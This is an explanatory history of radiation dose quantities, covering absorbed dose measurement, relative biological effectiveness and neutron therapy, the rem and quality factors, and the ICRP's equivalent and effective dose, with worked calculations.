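The original theory also assumed that electrons lose energy smoothly, but they sometimes knock out another electron with enough energy to travel some distance. Newer theories allowed for this in the 1950s. The difference is small for walls similar to air, but it approaches 20 per cent for a small air-filled chamber with lead walls. With low-energy X-rays, the electrons travel such short distances that it is hard to make the cavity small enough, so an instrument calibrated against a free-air chamber does better.

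Cavity chambers made it possible to measure the dose from neutrons, which the roentgen had excluded. Recoiling hydrogen nuclei deposit about 90 per cent of the energy that tissue absorbs from fast neutrons. Air contains hardly any hydrogen, so the energy absorbed in air is a poor guide to the energy absorbed in a person. In 1950 Harald Rossi and Gioacchino Failla described chambers lined with gelatin mixed to match the composition of wet tissue. Conducting plastics rich in hydrogen later proved more convenient.

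### Chemical dosimeters

Radiation also causes chemical reactions, and chemists can measure how much product forms. The best-known chemical dosimeter is the Fricke solution, iron sulphate in dilute sulphuric acid. Radiation makes free radicals from the water, and these turn iron ions with a charge of +2 into ions with a charge of +3. The +3 ions absorb ultraviolet light, so a chemist can find how many have formed with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs.

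Gamma rays from cobalt-60 produce about 15.5 of these ions for every 100 electronvolts the solution absorbs. One gray converts about 1.6 millionths of a mole of iron per litre, which is too little to measure accurately, so the solution is most useful from tens of grays to a few hundred. The solution is mostly water and absorbs energy much as soft tissue does, and it can fill a container of any shape.

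The yield depends on the type of radiation, though. Alpha particles produce only about a third as many ions as gamma rays for the same energy, because the free radicals form so close together that many recombine before they reach any iron. The chemist must therefore know the type of radiation to calculate the absorbed dose from the reading.

### Converting roentgens to grays

Hospitals had thousands of instruments that read in roentgens, so most users of the rad arrived at it by conversion. For air the calculation has one step. One roentgen frees 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulombs per kilogram, and each coulomb represents 33.97 joules:

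(2.58 × 10⁻⁴ C/kg) × (33.97 J/C) = 8.76 × 10⁻³ J/kg

One roentgen corresponds to an absorbed dose of about 8.8 milligray in air. The ICRU obtained 8.77 milligray in 1956 by using 34 electronvolts per ion pair.

For any other material, the physicist multiplies the dose to air per roentgen by the ratio of the material's energy-absorption coefficient to that of air. Each coefficient gives the fraction of a beam's energy that a thin layer takes up. The product is a factor *f*, and the absorbed dose is *f* times the exposure. The table shows the values of *f* that radiologists used in the late 1950s and 1960s, converted into milligrays per roentgen.

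| Radiation | Muscle or soft tissue | Bone | Bone divided by muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 keV photons | 9.1 | 44 | 4.8 |
| X-rays from a 250-kilovolt tube | 9.5 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 MeV photons | 9.6 | 9.2 | 0.96 |

At 30 keV the photoelectric effect dominates in bone because of its calcium and phosphorus. At 1 MeV nearly all the interactions are Compton scattering, which depends only on the number of electrons per gram. Hydrogen has about twice as many electrons per gram as the other elements in the body. Muscle is about 10 per cent hydrogen by weight and bone about 6 per cent, so at 1 MeV muscle absorbs slightly more energy per gram than bone.

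The ICRU worked through a typical treatment in which a 250-kilovolt machine delivers 1,000 roentgens at the position of the patient's skin, measured without the patient. Radiation scattered back from the body adds another 36 per cent, so the skin absorbs 1,000 × 1.36 × 0.95 rads, or 12.9 Gy. Deeper in the body, where the beam has fallen to 80 per cent of its level at the skin, soft tissue absorbs 10.3 Gy and bone 19.1 Gy. A doctor who recorded only roentgens could not have seen from the record that the bone was absorbing nearly twice as much energy per gram as the soft tissue.

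The bone figures depend on which bone the calculation assumes. Published values for calcium ranged from 11 per cent by weight in long bones and ribs to 20 per cent in the skull. The ICRU used 14.7 per cent, a value for the thigh bone, and said it had chosen the data arbitrarily as roughly representative.

Multiplying by *f* also works only where the electrons entering a small volume balance those leaving it, which is not the case near the surface of a bone. When the tube runs at 250 kilovolts, electrons from the bone travel up to 0.7 millimetres into the soft tissue, so cells within that distance absorb a dose between the soft-tissue and bone figures.

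With cobalt-60 gamma rays, the balance between electrons entering and leaving the tissue fails at the skin. Most of the electrons that the photons set in motion travel forward, and hardly any arrive from the air in front of the patient. The skin surface therefore absorbs much less energy per kilogram than tissue a few millimetres down, which spares the skin during treatment, although the exposure is about the same at both depths. A thin-walled cavity chamber can detect this difference, which a measurement in roentgens would miss.

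### A fatal dose of 280 joules

The ICRU's main argument for absorbed dose was that only energy imparted to the tissue can injure it. The amount needed to kill is nevertheless strangely small. Without treatment, about 4 Gy to the whole body within a few hours kills roughly half of the people who receive it. In a person weighing 70 kilograms that comes to

4 J/kg × 70 kg = 280 J

The same energy would lift the person about 40 centimetres off the ground. Three millilitres of coffee release as much heat when they cool from 60 °C to body temperature. If all of this energy became heat spread evenly through the body, it would warm the person by about a thousandth of a degree.

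Radiation kills because it delivers its energy in concentrated amounts to single molecules. At body temperature, the random motion of a molecule carries about 0.04 electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few electronvolts, and ionizing a water molecule takes more than ten. Warming the body by a thousandth of a degree raises the energy of each molecule by about one part in 300,000 and breaks no bonds. Radiation with the same total energy ionizes about one molecule in 40 million and leaves almost all the others unchanged.

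A few of those ionizations occur in or beside DNA. Radiobiologists estimate that each gray of X-rays breaks both strands of the double helix in about 20 to 40 places per cell, so 4 Gy causes roughly a hundred breaks or more. Cells repair most of them, but one faulty repair can stop a cell from dividing. The bone marrow suffers early because its cells must divide constantly to replace blood cells. Deaths from doses around 4 Gy usually occur in the following weeks, from infection or bleeding. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the ICRP judged in 1950 that external radiation probably did its most dangerous damage in the blood-forming organs.

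A dose of 4 Gy is fatal only under the stated conditions. Radiotherapists commonly give a solid tumour 60 to 80 Gy, and the patient survives because the beam covers a small part of the body and the treatment takes weeks, usually at about 2 Gy a session. Absorbed dose describes one place and does not measure the rate of delivery, so to predict an injury a doctor also needs to know which tissues received the energy and over what time.

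### What microdosimetry adds

Absorbed dose is an average, so even when the place and time are known, it may not describe what happened in something as small as a cell. In a footnote to its 1962 definition, the ICRU said that where chance variations around the mean matter, a physicist also needs to describe how the absorbed energy is distributed on a microscopic scale. Harald Rossi, who helped draft that report, was already developing the methods that became microdosimetry.

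Microdosimetry replaces the mean energy with the energy that one small volume actually receives. Dividing that energy by the volume's mass gives the specific energy, *z*, also in grays. Repeated measurements under identical conditions give different values of *z*, and the absorbed dose is their average. The spread around that average depends on the type of radiation.

A cell nucleus 8 micrometres across has a mass of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ kilograms, and a particle that crosses it travels about 5 micrometres inside on average. An electron from cobalt-60 gamma rays that loses 0.25 keV per micrometre gives the nucleus a specific energy of about 0.8 milligray in one crossing. An alpha particle that loses 100 keV per micrometre gives it about 320 milligray.

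When tissue receives an absorbed dose of 1 milligray from gamma rays, each nucleus receives a little over one electron track on average, and about three nuclei in ten receive none. When the same dose comes from alpha particles, only about one nucleus in 300 is crossed, and that one receives hundreds of times the average dose, so hardly any cell receives close to 1 milligray.

No instrument fits inside a cell nucleus, so Rossi and his colleagues used a larger substitute. A hollow sphere of tissue-like plastic 2 centimetres across, filled with a tissue-like gas about 27,000 times less dense than tissue, takes as much energy from a passing particle as a sphere of tissue 0.75 micrometres across. The gas amplifies the charge from each particle, and the experimenter records each event separately. By 1959 the group was using a simulated sphere of this size to measure how neutrons of different energies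 deposit their energy.

The measurements show how unevenly energy arrives, but not how much harm follows. The harm depends on how the cell responds, which varies with the tissue, oxygen supply, dose rate and kind of injury. Only biological experiments could supply factors for this response. The ICRU wrote in 1956 that absorbed dose was "as far as we can go with physical measurements at the present time".

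## Dose equivalent and equivalent dose, weighted for the type of radiation

Radiobiologists compare two radiations by finding the dose of each that does the same damage. The relative biological effectiveness (RBE) of a radiation is

RBE = *D*(reference) / *D*(test)

where the two absorbed doses produce the same effect under the same conditions. The reference is usually X-rays or gamma rays. If 1 Gy of fast neutrons kills as many cells as 3 Gy of X-rays, the neutrons have an RBE of 3.

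To find the doses of X-rays and neutrons that cause the same effect, a researcher divides animals or cell cultures into groups, gives each group a different dose of X-rays and plots the effect against the dose. Other groups receive neutrons on the same schedule, which gives a second curve. The researcher then chooses a level of effect, such as the death of half the animals, reads the dose that causes it from each curve, and divides the X-ray dose by the neutron dose.

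*The Response of a Mouse Sarcoma to Single and Divided Doses* reports an experiment of this kind. A single dose of 5 Gy of fast neutrons had the same effect as about 15.5 Gy of X-rays, an RBE of 3.1. The RBE varied even with one tumour and one neutron beam, from 2.4 to 3.3 across all the single doses and from 2.6 to 3.9 when the researchers split the dose into two halves 48 hours apart.

### The first neutron experiments

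James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and within a few years Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley was producing neutron beams strong enough to irradiate animals. His brother John Lawrence, a physician, reported in *The Comparative Effects of Neutrons and X-Rays on the Whole Body* (1937) that neutrons did more damage than X-rays for the same ionization in a small bakelite-walled chamber. He advised that people working with neutrons should receive no more than a quarter of the daily dose then accepted for X-rays, and warned that the long-term effects of small doses were unknown.

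Other researchers irradiated wheat seedlings, fruit-fly eggs, fern spores and mice. The X-ray dose needed for the same effect was two to five times the neutron dose. In *Comparative Effects of Neutrons and X-rays on Three Tumors Irradiated in vitro*, Axelrod, Aebersold and Lawrence attributed the difference to neutrons concentrating their ionization in small regions, while X-rays spread theirs out.

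These early ratios compared chamber readings, but an air-filled chamber calibrated with X-rays misses much of the energy that neutrons leave in tissue, because its walls contain little hydrogen. The Berkeley doctors measured neutrons in a unit they called the n, the amount of neutron radiation that gave the same reading as one roentgen of X-rays on a Victoreen chamber, a common hospital instrument. Svensson and Landberg (1994), in *Neutron Therapy*, report that one n left about 2.5 rad in tissue, whereas one roentgen of X-rays leaves about 0.95 rad.

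If that conversion holds for the animal experiments, a ratio of 5 between the readings becomes

(5 × 0.95) / (1 × 2.5) = 1.9

in absorbed dose, and a ratio of 2 becomes 0.76, which would make the neutrons less harmful than X-rays for the same energy. The conversion depends on the chamber and on the neutron energies, so this is only a rough check. Some of the extra harm that researchers credited to neutrons was nevertheless harm from energy their instruments had not registered. The rest was real, since the mouse sarcoma experiment compared absorbed doses in rads and still found an RBE of around 3.

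### Robert Stone's patients

The radiologist Robert Stone began treating cancer patients with the Berkeley neutrons in September 1938. By June 1939 he had treated 24 people with advanced cancer, most of them with a single irradiation. Svensson and Landberg estimate that their skin received between 1.5 and 6.5 Gy. Using a larger cyclotron, Stone treated another 226 patients between the end of 1939 and 1943, usually in many sessions.

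All but one of the patients in the second series had cancers that no other treatment could have cured. The exception was a man with a tumour of the larynx. Stone gave him 19 treatments over 48 days through two beams from opposite sides of the neck, with 500 n to the skin on each side. Each beam delivered about 12.5 Gy, and since each also reached the far side, the total dose was about 20 Gy. Five years later the skin and the tissue beneath it had become fixed to the larynx, and the whole area felt hard. Stone thought X-rays might have cured him with much less damage.

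Stone measured the dose with a chamber, but he judged when to stop partly by the patient's skin. He considered a treatment complete only when the skin had clearly reddened, and in most cases some of the outer skin also broke down. The skin reaction was a reasonable guide with X-rays, because doctors knew from experience how severe the late damage would be after a given early reaction. With neutrons, the late damage was much worse than the early reaction had led him to expect.

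The later explanation was that cells repair less damage between neutron treatments than between X-ray treatments, so more of the damage from divided neutron doses accumulates. In the 1960s Jack Fowler and his colleagues, preparing for new trials in London, argued that for this reason Stone's total doses had probably been too high. With an RBE of 3, the 20 Gy given to the man with the tumour of the larynx was equivalent to 60 Gy of X-rays, an ordinary dose for a solid tumour, but with an RBE of 5 for late damage it was equivalent to 100 Gy.

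Stone's cases are not enough to determine the RBE, because he had no comparison group treated with X-rays and nobody drew up plans of how the dose varied across the body. The beam was fixed horizontally and penetrated only about as well as 250-kilovolt X-rays, so the way it spread its dose may have caused part of the damage. The cases do show that one patient's early and late reactions to neutrons did not correspond to the same X-ray dose.

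Accounts differ on why the treatment ended. Fermilab's *History of Neutron Therapy* attributes it to the wartime need for the cyclotron, while Svensson and Landberg attribute it to the injuries. In 1948 Stone wrote that neutrons had caused "such bad late sequelae in proportion to the few good results" that doctors should not continue with them.

Doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London tried again in the late 1960s with a similar beam, better planning and a standard dose of 14.4 Gy in 12 treatments. In patients with advanced head and neck cancers, neutrons controlled 76 per cent of the tumours in the treated area, against 19 per cent for photons. A later report on the trials found significantly more severe complications after neutrons, and a trial in Edinburgh found more injuries and no advantage. The two centres divided the dose differently, so neither result is conclusive. *Clinical Radiobiology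 of Fast Neutron Therapy* attributes the injuries in the first American patients to ignorance of how the RBE changes with dose.

### From the reb to the rem

A doctor can adjust the dose after seeing how a patient's skin reacts, but a plutonium works needs a rule that holds before anyone is hurt. Herbert Parker gave Hanford such a rule by weighting the dose in rep. He first called the weighted unit the reb, for "roentgen equivalent biological", but changed the name to rem, for "roentgen equivalent man", because reb and rep sounded too much alike.

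In June 1948 an American subcommittee under Gioacchino Failla met in Chicago and set the RBE at 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and beta rays, 5 for slow ("thermal") neutrons, and 10 for fast neutrons and alpha particles. In September 1949 American, British and Canadian experts met at Chalk River in Canada and raised the figure for alpha particles to 20. The ICRP adopted the main points of their agreement in London the next year.

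The National Committee on Radiation Protection, the forerunner of today's NCRP, first published the full reasoning behind the factors in 1954, in *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*. The committee had many years' experience of people working with X-rays but no comparably long experience with neutrons, so it relied mainly on evidence from animals and from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

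The animal evidence on fast neutrons was inconsistent. Neutrons killed mice at a quarter to a fifth of the lethal X-ray dose. Periodic blood counts in animals exposed over long periods suggested an RBE below 5 for the blood-forming organs, but there was some evidence of an RBE above 5 for sterility and cataract. In one experiment, most mice given neutrons developed cataracts before they died, while few given X-rays did, so the RBE was considerably higher for cataract than for death. The RBE for cataract rose further when the mice received small daily treatments instead.

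The committee chose 10 for all these organs because it wanted one figure that would be safe for the most sensitive of them. It admitted that the choice was highly controversial, especially for cataract. Cataracts take so long to form in mice that many mice, including unirradiated ones, died of other causes first, and percentages based on the few survivors were unstable. The experiments also used doses large enough to cause obvious damage, and nobody knew whether the ratio was the same at the low doses workers received. If the lens can recover completely from a small dose, neither type of radiation causes cataracts below some level, and the ratio has no meaning there.

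The committee had no direct data from mammals for alpha particles. It judged 20 to be "ample" because the RBE seemed to level off, or perhaps fall, once ionization became very dense.

The rem now needed a new definition, since the ICRU had replaced the rep with the rad in 1953 without saying anything about the rem. It had not even discussed the matter, for lack of time. The ICRP decided to keep the unit, and the committee defined it by the relation

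dose in rem = dose in rad × RBE

The change made the rem larger by a ratio of 100 to 93, too little to matter for protection. The committee set the RBE at 1 for X-rays from tubes running at up to about 200 kilovolts, because most of what doctors knew about injuries to staff came from such machines. All other RBE values depend on this choice of reference. Many radiobiologists preferred to use radium gamma rays, which ionize more sparsely and do less harm per rad. On their scale, ordinary X-rays had an RBE of 1.5, and fast neutrons had an RBE of 15 instead of the committee's 10.

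The committee's example shows that the rule was laborious to apply. A worker receives 80 millirad from X-rays and 20 millirad from neutrons in the same week. Half of the neutron dose comes from sparsely ionizing particles, which have a weight of 1, and half from densely ionizing particles, which have a weight of 10. The total is 90 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 190 millirem. Multiplying the whole neutron dose by 10 would have given 280 millirem. The committee added that there was no simple and direct way to measure the two halves separately.

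### Quality factors from 1962

By the end of the 1950s, radiobiologists used "RBE" for a ratio measured in a particular experiment, which might be 2.4 for one dose and 3.3 for another, while safety officers used it for a number from a table. The ICRU expressed misgivings about this double usage in 1959, and in 1962 it reserved "RBE" for radiobiology and called the number in the table the quality factor.

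It called the resulting quantity the dose equivalent, defined as

dose equivalent = absorbed dose × quality factor × other modifying factors

Another factor, the distribution factor, accounted for radioactive material that settles unevenly in the body. The unit remained the rem. The ICRU agreed on this wording with the ICRP and acknowledged that it left some theoretical questions open, including the physical dimensions of the quantities. It accepted the definition because people working in radiation protection needed an unambiguous scale immediately.

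The separation was mainly one of vocabulary, but in practice it meant that a new measurement of an RBE no longer implied that everyone's recorded dose was wrong. The commissions could look at the evidence as a whole and decide when to change the factor.

The quality factors rarely changed. In 1977 the ICRP defined the quality factor by the linear energy transfer (LET) of the charged particles in water, using the same steps as the American committee's table of 1954. When the LET was unknown, it allowed approximate values of 10 for neutrons and 20 for alpha particles. The ICRP had used 10 for alpha particles in its calculations since the late 1950s, so the increase restored the Chalk River figure. In 1979 the General Conference on Weights and Measures named the new unit of dose equivalent, equal to 100 rem, after the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert.

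In experiments on animals and cells in the 1970s and early 1980s, the RBE of neutrons rose as the dose fell. At its Paris meeting in 1985 the ICRP doubled the approximate quality factor for neutrons to 20, as an interim measure.

### What the new bomb dosimetry changed

For twenty years scientists had thought that the atomic-bomb survivors could show the effect of neutrons on people directly. Under the dose estimates in use from 1965, many neutrons had reached survivors in Hiroshima and very few had reached those in Nagasaki. Leukaemia was more common in Hiroshima for the same total dose, so analysts attributed the excess to neutrons and used the difference between the cities to estimate an RBE for neutrons.

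The estimates for Hiroshima were always the weaker ones. Nobody ever exploded another bomb of that design, so the 1965 calculations relied on measurements from other weapons and from a reactor on a tower in the Nevada desert. In the early 1980s physicists recalculated how the radiation left the bomb and travelled through the air. The Hiroshima bomb had a thick steel case, which slowed its neutrons, and Hiroshima's humid summer air absorbed more of them than desert air does.

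The revised system of 1986, DS86, cut the estimated neutron dose in Hiroshima to about a tenth of the earlier figure and raised the estimated gamma-ray dose. This largely removed the difference between Hiroshima and Nagasaki in cancer per unit of dose, which had been the main human evidence for the neutron RBE.

A calculation shows why researchers can no longer learn much about neutrons from the survivors. Suppose a survivor absorbed 1 Gy, 1 per cent of it from neutrons. With a neutron factor of 10, the weighted dose is 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. With a factor of 20, it is 1.19. Doubling the factor raises the weighted dose by 9 per cent, which is well within the uncertainty of the cancer rates. Researchers have usually used a factor of 10, although the ICRP's is about twice that, and this choice has made little difference to their estimates for gamma rays.

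Later measurements of radioactivity in Hiroshima's building materials suggested for a time that DS86 had underestimated the neutrons far from the explosion. A further revision in 2002 resolved most of the discrepancy and left the neutron doses small. The revisions made the survivors' data better evidence on the effects of gamma rays, because neutrons contributed so little to the doses. The factor for neutrons has since been based on experiments with animals and cells.

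### From a point to a whole organ

The dose equivalent of 1962 and 1977 applied to a point in the body. To calculate it exactly, a physicist had to know the LET of every charged particle passing that point and weight each part of the absorbed dose accordingly. In its 1990 recommendations, published in 1991, the ICRP replaced it for protection purposes with equivalent dose, which describes a whole organ:

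H_T = Σ w_R × D_T,R

D_T,R is the mean absorbed dose in organ T from radiation R, and w_R is that radiation's weighting factor. Σ means the sum of the products w_R × D_T,R for all the radiations.

The new definition differs from the old one in two ways. The first is that it averages the dose over a tissue or organ. If the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, and the cells are equally sensitive, the mean dose is enough to estimate the risk. A liver in which half the tissue receives 2 mGy and the other half nothing then has the same risk as one that receives 1 mGy throughout. The mean is a poor guide when the dose reaches only the sensitive cells or misses them, so for bone the commission averages over the thin layers of cells that can become cancerous.

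The American committee had already accepted an organ average in 1954 when the dose was fairly even. When it was uneven, the committee used the region with the highest dose, such as the most exposed square centimetre of skin or about one cubic centimetre of blood-forming tissue. That rule suits injuries from cell killing, because a small area of skin can burn however little dose the rest receives. The ICRP's average is suited to cancer, so the ICRP kept the one-square-centimetre rule for its skin limits, which are meant to prevent burns.

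The second difference is that the quality factor depended on the particles at the point of interest inside the body, whereas the weighting factor depends on the radiation that strikes the body or that radioactive material inside it emits. When a person is exposed to 1 MeV neutrons, the same weighting factor applies to every organ, although the mixture of particles in the liver differs from that in the skin.

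This sacrifices detail that the commission considered more precise than the biology justified. It also made the quantity easier to calculate from a known beam and impossible to measure directly, since no instrument can record the mean dose throughout a living organ. The ICRP kept dose equivalent at a point for the quantities that dosimeters estimate, with a revised relation between quality factor and LET:

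| LET in water (keV per micrometre) | Quality factor, 1977 | Quality factor, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 53 | 10 | 14.8 |
| 175 | 20 | 22.7 |

The 1991 factor peaks at 30 for an LET of 100 keV/μm and then falls. A particle that ionizes more densely deposits more energy in a cell than it takes to do the damage, and the excess does no further damage. The American committee had already suspected such a decline in 1954.

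The weighting factor was 1 for photons and electrons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons it varied across five energy bands. It was 5 below 10 keV, 10 up to 100 keV, 20 between 100 keV and 2 MeV, and then 10 and finally 5 at higher energies. A neutron dose at 99 keV therefore counted half as much as the same dose at 101 keV, though cells would not respond so differently to the two.

The revision in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) replaced the steps with a continuous curve. With the neutron energy *E* in MeV, the factor is

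- below 1 MeV: w_R = 2.5 + 18.2 × exp(−[ln *E*]² / 6)
- from 1 to 50 MeV: w_R = 5 + 17 × exp(−[ln 2*E*]² / 6)
- above 50 MeV: w_R = 2.5 + 3.25 × exp(−[ln 0.04*E*]² / 6)

At 0.2 MeV the curve gives 14, where the steps gave 20. At 1 MeV it gives 20.7, close to its peak. The factor for very slow neutrons fell from 5 to 2.5, because in a body the size of a human they deliver much of their dose indirectly, when hydrogen captures them and emits gamma rays, which have a factor of 1. The sparsely ionizing half in the 1954 example raised the same problem, but now the commission has built the allowance into the factor. The commission also lowered the factor for protons from 5 to 2 and added a value for charged pions, short-lived particles that cosmic rays produce.

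### One exposure under each set of weights

Suppose an organ absorbs 2 mGy from gamma rays and 0.5 mGy from 1 MeV neutrons, both spread evenly so that the dose at any point equals the mean. The absorbed dose is 2.5 mGy under every system. The table gives every weighted dose in millisieverts, although before 1979 people would have written 7 mSv as 0.7 rem.

| Weights | Factor for the neutrons | Calculation | Result |
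|---|---|---|---|
| American committee's RBE, 1948 | 10 | 2 + 0.5 × 10 | 7 mSv |
| ICRP's quality factor, 1977 | 10 | 2 + 0.5 × 10 | 7 mSv |
| ICRP's interim quality factor, 1985 | 20 | 2 + 0.5 × 20 | 12 mSv |
| ICRP's weighting factor, 1991 | 20 | 2 + 0.5 × 20 | 12 mSv |
| ICRP's weighting factor, 2007 | 20.7 | 2 + 0.5 × 20.7 | 12.4 mSv |

The neutrons supply a fifth of the energy. They account for about 70 per cent of the weighted dose with a factor of 10, and for more than 80 per cent with the higher factor used since 1985. A worker whose record showed 7 mSv for this exposure in 1980 would have had 12 mSv recorded for the same exposure in 1992, although the injury it was likely to cause had not changed.

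The first row uses the simpler rule, as most people did. If half the neutron dose came from sparsely ionizing particles, as in the 1954 example, the American committee's full procedure would give 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75 mSv.

### Can one factor stand for many RBEs?

The obvious objection to all these tables is that the RBE of any radiation varies with the size of the dose, the tissue and the kind of harm.

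The dependence on dose follows from the shape of the curves. In many experiments on cell killing, the effect of X-rays rises as α*D* + β*D*². The first term stands for damage from single tracks, and the second for damage that needs two tracks close together. Densely ionizing radiation has a much larger α, because one track is often enough. Take invented but plausible values: α is 0.2 per gray for X-rays and 1 per gray for neutrons, and β is 0.02 per gray squared for both. The neutron dose *d* that matches an X-ray dose *D* then satisfies

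0.2*D* + 0.02*D*² = *d* + 0.02*d*²

An X-ray dose of 20 Gy makes the left side 12, and a neutron dose of *d* = 10 Gy makes the right side 12, so the RBE is 2. At 5 Gy of X-rays, the matching neutron dose is about 1.46 Gy and the RBE is 3.4. At 0.5 Gy of X-rays, the RBE is 4.8. As the dose shrinks, the squared terms become negligible and the RBE approaches 1 / 0.2 = 5.

This is one reason the factors used for protection are larger than the RBEs measured in experiments with large single doses. Workers' doses are small, so the commissions look for the RBE at the low end of the curve, where effects are hardest to detect and any estimate is partly an extrapolation.

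The RBE also depends on the tissue and the type of harm. The American committee illustrated this with two imaginary kinds of cell. X-rays kill the first at 1,000 rad and neutrons kill it at 200, an RBE of 5. X-rays kill the second at 2,000 rad and neutrons kill it at 500, an RBE of 4. No single multiplier works for both, so a body containing both kinds of cell cannot suffer exactly the same injuries from the two radiations. For mutations of single genes, the committee noted that alpha particles were no more effective than X-rays and sometimes less, because a dense track wastes most of its energy on a target that small. Studies of people with alpha emitters in their bodies point to an RBE of roughly 10 to 20 for cancers of the lung and liver and a lower one for leukaemia and bone cancer.

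As early as 1954 the American committee wrote that radiations cannot be exactly equivalent when more than one effect occurs. It chose the factor for the most critical organ so that the others would be safe too. The ICRP says that it chooses its reference values by judgement from a range of studies, and that for regulatory purposes it fixes them by convention and treats them as free of uncertainty. Fixed values are necessary for dose limits because two laboratories that measure the same neutrons must get the same figure. Without them, each laboratory could choose a different RBE from the literature.

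That defence holds only for planning and for setting limits. If a worker develops cancer after receiving neutrons, a factor set by convention cannot establish how much the radiation contributed. The ICRP accepts this, and for individuals it recommends returning to the absorbed dose in the organ and applying an RBE suited to the disease, with its uncertainty. The official factor is then only one starting point for the assessment.

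### Publication 147 and the case against equivalent dose

The ICRP set limits in equivalent dose for the lens of the eye, the skin, and the hands and feet to prevent tissue reactions. In Publication 147, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, it concluded that equivalent dose was the wrong quantity for these limits. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), who wrote the publication on the commission's behalf, recommend setting the limits in absorbed dose. They describe equivalent dose as an intermediate step in calculating effective dose, the sum over all the organs, and conclude that radiological protection does not need it as a separate quantity.

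Their main argument is that the ICRP chose the weights to match stochastic effects. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the publication, explains that the RBE tends to be lower for tissue reactions than for stochastic effects. Multiplying a skin dose from neutrons by 20 therefore usually exaggerates the danger of a burn. The change would also put limits against tissue reactions in grays and limits against cancer in sieverts, so readers could no longer mistake a dose to the eye for a dose to the whole body. The NCRP had already taken this approach in its 2018 recommendations for the United States.

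Newer work supports the claim about the size of the weights. Sato, Matsuya and Hamada (2024), in *Evaluation of relative biological effectiveness for diseases of the circulatory system*, combined a model of energy deposition in cells with five sets of animal experiments to calculate the RBE for neutrons striking a model of an adult man. The RBE was much lower than the ICRP's weighting factor for both skin reactions and diseases of the heart and blood vessels. It was lower for circulatory disease than for skin, partly because more of the dose in deep organs comes from gamma rays that the neutrons produce on the way in. With very slow neutrons, gamma rays supplied about 58 per cent of the dose to the skin and 90 per cent of the dose to the blood.

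The data behind the model are limited. Most of the experiments used large doses, several parameters came from the same researchers' earlier study of skin, and the difference between the two kinds of disease was only borderline significant (*P* = 0.064). The direction of the main result is less doubtful, since it agrees with decades-old reviews by the ICRP and the NCRP.

Limits set in absorbed dose would still need weighting, however. A gray of neutrons does more damage to the skin or the lens than a gray of gamma rays, so a limit in unweighted grays would give too little protection in a neutron field. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that radiation weighting for tissue reactions needs further consideration, and the ICRU and the ICRP have since suggested multiplying absorbed dose by an RBE for the particular injury where appropriate. The commission will then face the problem Failla's subcommittee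 faced in 1948. In mice, the RBE for cataract was higher than for death and rose as the daily doses became smaller, so a single factor for all tissue reactions might be too low for the eye.

The proposal has not yet taken effect. The ICRP said in 2021 that it expected to make the change in its next general recommendations and that the existing limits could continue until then. In June 2024 Sato and colleagues still described those recommendations as a task for the next decade. In 2026 the 2007 recommendations remain the basis of the system, and the limits for the lens, the skin, and the hands and feet are still set in equivalent dose.

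## Effective dose, weighted for the organs irradiated

Equivalent dose describes one organ at a time, but most exposures irradiate several organs unequally. A chest X-ray irradiates the lungs and breasts but gives the bladder almost no dose. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid. Inhaled plutonium irradiates the lungs, liver and skeleton for decades. To compare these exposures, or to add them up when one person has had two of them, a safety officer needs a single number that combines the organ doses.

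Until 1977 the ICRP had no effective dose and concentrated on "critical" organs, which it considered especially vulnerable. Hamada and Fujimichi list the blood-forming organs from 1950, the gonads from 1954 and, for shorter periods, the lens of the eye and the skin. Under this system, a worker whose lungs and liver both received almost the permitted dose counted as no worse off than one whose lungs alone did. A 1969 ICRP report objected that the system gave no way to add up the risks to different organs. Comparing organs properly would need a common scale for effects as different as cataracts, infertility, tumours and genetic damage.

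Jacobi (1975), in *The concept of the effective dose*, took up a suggestion from that report and proposed weighting each organ's dose for its contribution to the total harm, then adding the weighted doses. He was particularly concerned with limiting how much radioactive material a person could take into the body, and with combining the resulting dose with the dose from radiation outside it. The ICRP adopted the idea in 1977.

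### Adding up the organs

Jacobi assumed that at low doses the harm to each organ is proportional to its dose, and that the harm to the person is the sum of the harms to the organs. If *r*_T is the harm per sievert to organ T, and H_T is the organ's equivalent dose, the total harm is Σ *r*_T × H_T. The same harm would result from some uniform dose E to the whole body, for which the total is E × Σ *r*_T. Setting the two equal gives

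E = Σ w_T × H_T, where w_T = *r*_T / Σ *r*_T

E is the effective dose, and w_T is the tissue weighting factor, the organ's share of the total harm when every organ receives the same dose. The weights add up to 1, so 10 mSv to every organ is an effective dose of 10 mSv. Effective dose weights the absorbed dose twice, once for the type of radiation, which equivalent dose already includes, and once for the organ.

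Suppose a worker inhales radioactive dust that gives the lungs 20 mSv, the red bone marrow 5 mSv and the liver 10 mSv. The weights in force since 2007 are 0.12 for lung and marrow and 0.04 for liver, so the effective dose is

0.12 × 20 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.04 × 10 = 3.4 mSv

If the same worker also received 2 mSv from gamma rays that irradiated the whole body evenly, the total effective dose would be 5.4 mSv, a sum that a critical-organ system could not have produced.

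Radioactive material in a worker's body continues to deliver a dose after work ends. The ICRP therefore assigns the whole future dose to the year of intake, counting 50 years for adults and up to the age of 70 for children. This makes a large difference for plutonium-239, which delivers less than 10 per cent of its effective dose in the first year, according to Harrison and colleagues. It makes little difference for iodine-131, which delivers nearly all of its dose in that year.

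Physicists calculate organ doses in computer models of a standard man and a standard woman, built from medical scans. They average the male and female doses for each organ, then apply the weights to the averages. The effective dose therefore applies to an imaginary person, whom the ICRP calls the Reference Person.

The ICRP developed effective dose mainly for workers and left out age and sex, although both affect a person's risk. One purpose was to let employers and regulators compare the risk of radiation work with the risks of other jobs. Hospitals later adopted effective dose to compare types of scan.

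### Detriment

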